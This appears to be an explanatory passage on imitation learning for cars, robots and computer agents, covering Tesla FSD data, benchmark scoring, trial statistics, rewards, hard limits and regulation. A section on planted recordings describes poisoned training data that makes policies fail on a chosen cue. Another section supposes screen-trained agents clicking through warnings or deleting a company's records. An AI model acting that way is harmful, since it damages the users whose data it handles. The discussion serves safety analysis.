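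The former labellers who spoke to Reuters described FSD failing to stop for school buses, pull over for emergency vehicles or avoid construction zones. These situations are uncommon on an ordinary drive and call for behaviour that would be wrong at other times. Five of the labellers said Tesla had teams working specifically on school buses. The company also started projects in response to news reports and social media, including projects on railway crossings and sunlight that blinded the cameras.

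Adding cases one at a time is slow. Before Tesla launched its taxis in Austin, staff filmed the service area and labelled its signs and signals, and the Utah labelling department doubled to about 300 people. One former employee said the system had learned to handle particular manoeuvres on particular streets. Two said that each software update improved some behaviours and made others worse. These people saw selected clips, so their accounts show what kinds of failure occurred but not how often.

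Tesla's fixed-route tests in Europe do provide rates. Tesla had not trained FSD on these routes, which it chose for their difficult junctions.

| Situation | Tests | Passed without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalks | 47,474 | 99.7% |
| Intersections | 73,230 | 99.2% |
| Roundabouts | 6,974 | 98.9% |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 97.5% |
| Highway exits | 861 | 94.1% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 92.9% |
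| Avoiding bus lanes | 1,329 | 92.9% |

The system passed about 99% of some 233,000 tests across all situations, and Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. This is good evidence that learned driving can carry over to new streets. But each drive contains many tests, so the 2,267 failures work out at about one for every ten kilometres driven, though one intervention may count as a failure in more than one test.

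The crashes in poor visibility are less clear examples of missing cases. Electrek reports that NHTSA began with four crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian, and later had nine on its list and was examining six more possible incidents. Fog and glare can hide a pedestrian from any camera-based system, however varied its training. More examples would help only if they taught the system to recognise when it can't see well and to slow down.

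A setting can also take a policy beyond its training examples. If Tesla's graders reject clips of people driving far above the limit, a customer who sets a 50% offset is asking the system to drive at speeds that its graded examples seldom contain. Traficom similarly warns that a deep-learning system may struggle with situations it has not trained for, and it has been examining whether the approval process took enough account of unusually high speeds.

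Robots also fail after mistakes that their teachers didn't make, as Sobol Mark and colleagues found with their marshmallow task.

### Planted and corrupted recordings

A company that trains on millions of hours of online video can't have people watch it all, so somebody could plant recordings to make a future policy misbehave. In published experiments, many of them in simulation, researchers altered a small part of the data used to train policies by imitation. The resulting policies performed normally in ordinary tests but failed when a cue the researchers had chosen appeared.

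A large dataset offers limited protection. A driving policy learns what to do at a railway crossing mainly from the few clips that show one, even if it has trained on a million others. False examples of an uncommon situation can therefore do harm in that situation without much affecting the policy's average score.

These tests are less informative about open video than about datasets that already contain actions. A person who uploads a video doesn't directly choose its action labels. A filter may remove the clip, and if it doesn't, a labelling model infers the actions later. A test in which researchers edit the labels cannot show whether a planted video would pass the filter and receive the labels an attacker intended. It also doesn't show that anyone has planted demonstrations in the footage used to train a deployed machine.

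The risk of tampering also depends on where the recordings come from. Anyone can post a video online, but a company that pays people to wear cameras can at least trace a suspicious clip to the person who recorded it. To tamper with traffic-camera footage, someone would need to drive badly past the camera or get access to the recordings.

Recordings can also mislead without malice. Players stage pranks, and editors splice two attempts to look like one. The filter that Baker and colleagues used on Minecraft videos did not check whether somebody was playing seriously. If a cooking video runs at double speed and nobody corrects the timing, the reconstructed hands move twice as fast as the cook's did. A robot arm that copied them would have four times the kinetic energy it would have at the cook's pace.

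### When a learned behaviour gets a new job

Bad drivers make simulated traffic more realistic, as in ViBe, but a real car that copied them would be dangerous. Tesla's five-star drivers are better examples for a car to copy, though a simulator that contained only people like them would make testing too easy.

Removing the supervisor also changes the risk. Tesla argues in *Article 39* that FSD's safety doesn't depend on flawless driving, because the system works with an attentive person, and Traficom says risk is managed mainly by the driver monitoring the system and intervening. Evidence from supervised cars therefore doesn't automatically apply to driverless taxis, even if they run similar software. In a driverless taxi, a wrong turn that a supervisor would have stopped continues until the software or a remote operator corrects it.

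A habit that suits one body may be unsafe in another. Suppose a policy learns from car drivers to leave a one-second gap, and someone uses it to drive a lorry. At speed $v$, a vehicle that brakes at a constant rate $b$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 45 metres. A loaded lorry that brakes at only 4 metres per second squared needs about 78. A lorry following 25 metres behind the car will therefore hit it, even if both start to brake at the same instant. The car drivers may all have kept a gap adequate for their own vehicles.

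The same kind of mismatch can arise when household and factory robots learn from recordings of people. A person reaching past a colleague moves a forearm of a few kilograms and pulls back when they feel contact. A robot arm with ten times the moving mass has ten times the kinetic energy at the same speed, and without touch sensors it may keep pushing. Robot hands can also be weaker or clumsier than human hands, so it may be dangerous for a robot to carry a pan of hot oil with one hand, even if the cook in the video could do so safely.

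### Computer agents trained on screen recordings

People do careless things at computers, such as pasting passwords into ordinary documents, dismissing warnings without reading them and emptying the recycle bin without looking inside. An agent trained by behaviour cloning on screen recordings could learn to do the same. For example, it could learn to click "OK" when a warning appears, because that may be the most common response in the footage.

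An agent can learn unsafe behaviour even from people who were being careful. Someone who deletes a folder may know that a colleague has a copy, but a recording of the screen doesn't show that. The agent may also have access to more files than the person did and work through them faster, so a habit that set one person back an afternoon could lead it to destroy a company's records.

For now, the claim that an agent copies unsafe behaviour from recordings is inferred from how the training works and has not been observed. The tests of FDM-1 and of Lu and colleagues' agent measured how well each carried out computer tasks, and an agent can do well on such tests while leaving a password in an open document. To observe copying, researchers would have to compare how often people in the recordings take a careless step with how often the trained agent takes it. A single wrongly deleted folder would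 not show copying, because the agent might have misread the folder's name.

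## Testing and correcting the learned behaviour

The easiest way to test a policy is to run it on recordings it was not trained on and count how often it picks the action the person took. This requires no robot, car or simulator, but a high score is weak evidence of safety, partly because it gives every moment the same weight. Suppose a driving policy chooses an action ten times a second, and a child runs into the road once during an hour's drive. The two seconds that matter account for 20 of 36,000 decisions, so a policy that gets all 20 wrong can still match the driver's actions 99.94% of the time.

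The recording also continues as the person made it, whatever the policy would have done, so the policy never has to deal with its own mistakes. This is how the Pong player with the extra clue could predict better but play worse.

### What a closed-loop test adds

A closed-loop test lets a policy's errors build up as they would in use. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, ran the motion predictor Wayformer in two ways. Its simulated traffic scored 0.575 for realism when it followed each prediction for half a second before making another, but only 0.338 when it made a new prediction every tenth of a second and so had to build on its own output five times as often. A test on recordings could not have revealed this difference, because both runs used the same predictor.

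The result also depends on how the other road users behave. Montali and colleagues note that replayed traffic seems too aggressive, since a recorded car will not give way, while cars that follow simple rules are too accommodating. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested policies among replayed traffic, rule-following cars and copies of the policy itself. SMART, the model that predicts motion tokens, collided in 4.4% of tests with replayed traffic and 6.1% with copies of itself. In some of the collisions in replayed traffic, a recorded car hit the tested car from behind, so the researchers also counted the collisions that the tested car caused.

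### When a human-like score rewards unsafe driving

The self-driving company Waymo runs the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a widely used closed-loop test of simulated traffic. For each scene, an entrant's model receives a map and one second of recorded traffic, then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The score depends on how probable the real outcome is, judging by the 32 simulations.

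Comparing whole scenes would be impractical, so the challenge began with nine measures. Four describe motion, such as speed and turning, three describe interactions, including collisions, and two describe position on the road. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page adds a tenth for 2025, which records whether a vehicle ran a red light. The overall score is

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j w_j\, m_{ij},$$

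where $m_{ij}$ is the estimated likelihood of what really happened in scene $i$ on measure $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that measure. In 2023 collisions and leaving the road counted twice as much as the others.

Suppose a car crashes in 2 of the 32 versions. The model scores roughly 30/32, or 0.94, on the collision measure if the real driver did not crash, but only 0.06 if the real driver did. In the second case, a model that crashed more often would have scored higher. Similarly, a model that stops at a red light in all 32 versions scores lower if the recorded driver went through it.

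Scoring by likeness to the recordings is reasonable for simulated traffic. Montali and colleagues warn that designing a model to avoid collisions amounts to "trimming the tail of the distribution", because some real drivers are distracted. They add that counting collisions alone does not measure realism, since a car that never moves will cause none. But the challenge scores the simulated self-driving car by the same standard as the traffic around it, so a car that drives more safely than the person in the recording can lose marks for it.

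Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026 but has kept the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page. The best published scores are now almost equal. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865, *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* reports 0.7858, and Ahmadi and colleagues' system reached 0.7857. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), whose model lets users adjust how the simulated drivers behave, reports 0.7145. Its lower score comes mostly from collisions and leaving the road.

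The second and third of those leading systems were trained with the realism score as their reward. In *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation*, for example, training favoured simulations that scored above 0.77 and discouraged those that scored below it. A high score therefore shows that the training worked, but it is less useful as independent evidence that the traffic is realistic.

Cornelisse and colleagues measured both realism and safety. Two of their policies learned mainly by self-play.

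| Policy | Human driving used in training | Realism score | Tests in which it caused a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 0.680 | 2.1% |
| Self-play kept close to human driving | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| SMART with closed-loop fine-tuning | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% |

The most human-like policy caused more than twice as many collisions as the policy in the middle row. But the least human-like policy was the worst of the three, so resembling people helps up to a point. Other road users expect a car to behave in familiar ways, but the policy trained only by self-play sped through narrow gaps.

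*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* reports a similar conflict. Adding CRAFT, a program that steers a traffic model away from dangerous moves, reduced collisions from 4.7% to 3.9% and traffic violations from 3.5% to 2.3%, but it also lowered the realism score from 0.765 to 0.719. The paper argues that this score rewards a model for copying drivers even when the sensors missed the reason for the drivers' actions.

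That may explain part of the drop, but the simulations also seem to have become less varied. With CRAFT, the average simulated path was closer to the recorded one (3.5 metres away instead of 3.9), but the closest of the 32 was further away (3.3 metres instead of 2.0). The realism score rewards variety, so less varied simulations would score lower even if they were all plausible.

### How little a short trial can show

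Suppose a robot succeeds in all 20 of its test attempts. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 20 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

A robot that fails about one time in seven could therefore pass the test without a failure. For longer trials, $n$ attempts without a failure rule out failure rates above approximately $3/n$.

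Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, gave each policy 15 attempts at each of five main tasks, and robot papers often report trials of about this size. A score of 13 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Combining the tasks gives a larger sample. Their method succeeded in 64 of 75 attempts, compared with 31 for the policy it started from, and chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. The best rival method succeeded in 57, and a difference of seven could easily be luck.

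Trials of this size can show that a robot has become more useful, but they provide almost no information about rare injuries. To show with 95% confidence that a robot hurts someone in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, its developers would need about 30,000 tasks without an injury. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours. For a car, ruling out more than one death per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a death. A major software update can change the car's behaviour, so some of the miles driven before it may no longer count.

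Simulators can provide more test driving. Cornelisse and colleagues tested each policy on 10,000 scenes, and their safer policies caused a collision in about 62 of them. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so each test covered at most 25 hours of driving, with roughly one collision every 24 minutes. This rate does not predict collisions on real roads, because the scenes are not a random sample of driving and replayed cars cannot react. Even so, a policy can be much safer than others in a simulator and still be far too dangerous for the road.

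### A benchmark for learning by watching

Robots that learn from human video are hard to compare because each laboratory uses its own tasks and equipment. *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared test called RoboReel. Six people recorded 2,000 videos of ten tabletop tasks, and the researchers built a simulated version of the same table. A robot policy receives a human video and must carry out the same task in the simulator. Half the videos also show unrelated objects on the table.

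The best methods gave the video directly to π0.5, the vision-language-action model that Kareer and colleagues also used. The table gives success rates for the version that picks out key moments in the video.

| Task | No unrelated objects | Unrelated objects in training and testing | Unrelated objects in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100.0% | 85.0% | 70.0% |
| Press a toaster button | 88.3% | 56.7% | 26.7% |
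| Put a bowl on a plate | 46.7% | 88.3% | 25.0% |
| Put a toy in a drawer and close it | 20.0% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Stack three cups | 8.3% | 8.3% | 11.7% |

Clutter that was absent from training reduced success on most tasks. Long tasks were hard even on a clear table, since a mistake at any step ruins the whole attempt. A different method, which learned only from human hand positions, could push a cube and close a drawer but struggled with tasks that required grasping.

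The researchers repeated three of the tasks on a real robot with two of the methods and found a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real success rates. This is encouraging, but there were only six pairs of results, so by the usual approximation the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99.

RoboReel also differs greatly from demonstrations in the wild, because its participants performed set tasks in a laboratory. It counts an attempt as successful if the objects end up in the right place, so a robot that slams a drawer shut gets the same mark as one that closes it gently.

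### Choosing better examples

If tests reveal unsafe behaviour, developers can change what the policy copies. Cornelisse and colleagues used only the path of the sensor-carrying car in each scene, which they say is usually the best in quality. This is easy to do, but it discards the paths of all other road users, including any useful recoveries, and does not establish that the chosen driver was safer.

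Another option is to train on difficult situations. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained policies for Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They built a program that estimated how likely each ten-second clip was to lead to a collision or near miss. On the most difficult 1% of test clips, policies trained by behaviour cloning collided or left the road 9.74% of the time when trained on all the data and 5.79% when trained only on the hardest 10%. Training only on the hardest 1% was less effective, at 7.66%, probably because it left too few examples. The method also required people to judge about 86,000 clips to train the program.

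### Adding rewards to imitation

Imitation gives a policy no direct reason to avoid a crash, only to do what people did. Lu and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning, with the combined objective

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(o_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid o)\big].$$

The first part is the reward the policy earns when it drives in a simulator, and the second is the behaviour-cloning objective, weighted by $\lambda$. The reward $R$ has one term for keeping clear of other vehicles and another for staying on the road. The first term is $\min(d-1,\,0)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. A car that passes 40 centimetres from a van loses 0.6 points, and one that leaves at least a metre loses nothing. The policy therefore has a reason to leave more room than the people in the recordings did.

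The following results are for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the clips. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and distance is relative to the human driver's on the full test set.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of clips | Failures, full test set | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation, similar to GAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
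| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest clips, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the best imitation method. On the full test set it did no better than closed-loop imitation, and it covered less distance. A small extra reward for progress recovered much of that distance without much loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse.

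The researchers examined 40 of the remaining failures from the combined method and 40 from closed-loop imitation. With the added reward, cases of clipping another object while passing fell from 16 to 8, but collisions after moving into another lane rose from none to 7. The reward had no term for keeping to a lane. In another 15 cases, a replayed car hit the tested car because the tested car had strayed from the recorded path, so the test itself caused some of the apparent failures.

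Since 2022, researchers have tried giving practice a much larger role. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy learned mainly from 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. It earned one point for reaching its destination and lost one for a collision or for leaving the road. A separate policy, cloned from 30 minutes of human driving, served as an anchor. Training penalised the main policy for differing from the anchor in the situations it met:

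$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss, $\tau$ is the anchor, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ. The anchor made the policy drive more slowly and leave larger gaps. Its crashes were also less severe, with 2.0% of collisions exceeding 15 miles per hour by the researchers' measure of impact, compared with 23.3% without the anchor.

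Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics chip, so computing power is a minor obstacle. The harder requirement is a simulator that can detect when something has gone wrong. Simulators can easily detect a collision between two cars, but few could detect a robot squeezing someone's hand too hard. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored policies still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of tests.

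### Hard limits

A reward makes a dangerous action less likely but does not rule it out. The same is true of CRAFT, which corrects a traffic model while it runs by multiplying the probability of each possible move by $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is a safety rating between 0 and 1. Suppose a dangerous move has a probability of 80% and a rating of 0.1, and a safe one has a probability of 20% and a rating of 0.9. With $\beta = 5$, the probability of the dangerous move falls to about 7%, whereas a hard limit would reduce it to zero.

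Developers can enforce a hard limit in a separate controller, which overrides the policy whatever it has learned. For example, a car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. With a reaction time of $t$ seconds and braking at a rate $b$, its speed $v$ must satisfy

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d,$$

where $d$ is now the distance it can see. In fog that hides everything beyond 30 metres, with $t = 0.5$ and $b = 6$ metres per second squared, the limit is about 58 km/h. This works even if everyone in the training footage drove through fog at 90, provided that the car estimates the visibility correctly.

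Limits can also cause failures. A robot hand limited to 5 newtons of force can hold the dry cup from the earlier example but will drop the wet one, which needs a firmer grip. Slowing down can be unsafe too. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, a car driven by a policy trained without imitation slowed in the middle of a junction, and another car hit it from behind.

Checking rules takes time. In the CRAFT experiments, choosing a move took about 2 milliseconds without any checks. Checking a full set of traffic rules raised that to 492 milliseconds and hardly reduced collisions. CRAFT's learned ratings took 77 milliseconds and worked better. Simple caps on speed or force are much faster to check, but they cannot express a rule such as "give way to the pedestrian".

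### Practice on the robot itself

Chen and colleagues used human video to help robots learn from their own failures. The average success rate rose from 40% to 81% across seven tasks, such as putting socks in a drawer.

They first trained three models on about a million samples of human video. One is a policy, one is a forward model, and one estimates how close a scene is to success. After a robot fails, the system works through moments from the failed attempt:

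1. It searches successful attempts for a moment that looks similar and is about as close to completion.
2. It uses that moment to generate several alternative actions suited to the current scene.
3. The forward model predicts the result of each action.
4. The third model rates the predicted results, and the best action becomes a training example for the policy.

The researchers tested the corrections directly by returning the robot to 30 moments of failure. The top-rated action led to success 19 times, the middle-rated one 10 times and the lowest-rated one once. The method depended on these ratings. When the system picked among the alternatives at random, the retrained policy succeeded 52.0% of the time on the five main tasks, compared with 62.7% for the policy without corrections.

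On the project webpage for *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the improvement as happening "without human intervention". People did not correct the robot's movements, but they provided 25 teleoperated demonstrations of each task, recorded whether each attempt succeeded and reset the scene afterwards. The robot also needed about 400 practice episodes to adapt its models, followed by two rounds of 20 attempts at each task.

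The method works best for small errors, such as a gripper that closes a few centimetres from its target. Eight of the 37 failures the researchers examined had changed the scene so much that the robot could no longer complete the task. The system should have rejected these, but it still used 18% of their frames for training. A larger drawback is that the robot has to fail before it can learn, which is acceptable when it is handling socks but not when it is handling hot oil or working near a child.

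### Rules and standards

Most existing rules concern what a machine does, regardless of how it learned to do it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect appears. In Europe, authorities must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver-assistance systems, and a 2022 EU regulation covers fully automated vehicles. Tesla applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer can show it is at least as safe as the rules require.

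ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. A companion document, ISO/TS 15066, sets limits on the force and pressure of contact between robots and the people working beside them. These limits apply whether an engineer programmed the movement or the robot learned it from video.

As adopted in 2024, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage and examine the origin of their data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting it. A developer using identifiable traffic-camera footage would have to acknowledge that it was collected to monitor traffic. However, the Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law, and its duties for AI built into products such as machinery were not due to apply before August 2027.

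The source of footage also doesn't show whether the people in it behaved safely. Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and a representative sample of drivers includes many who roll through stop signs.
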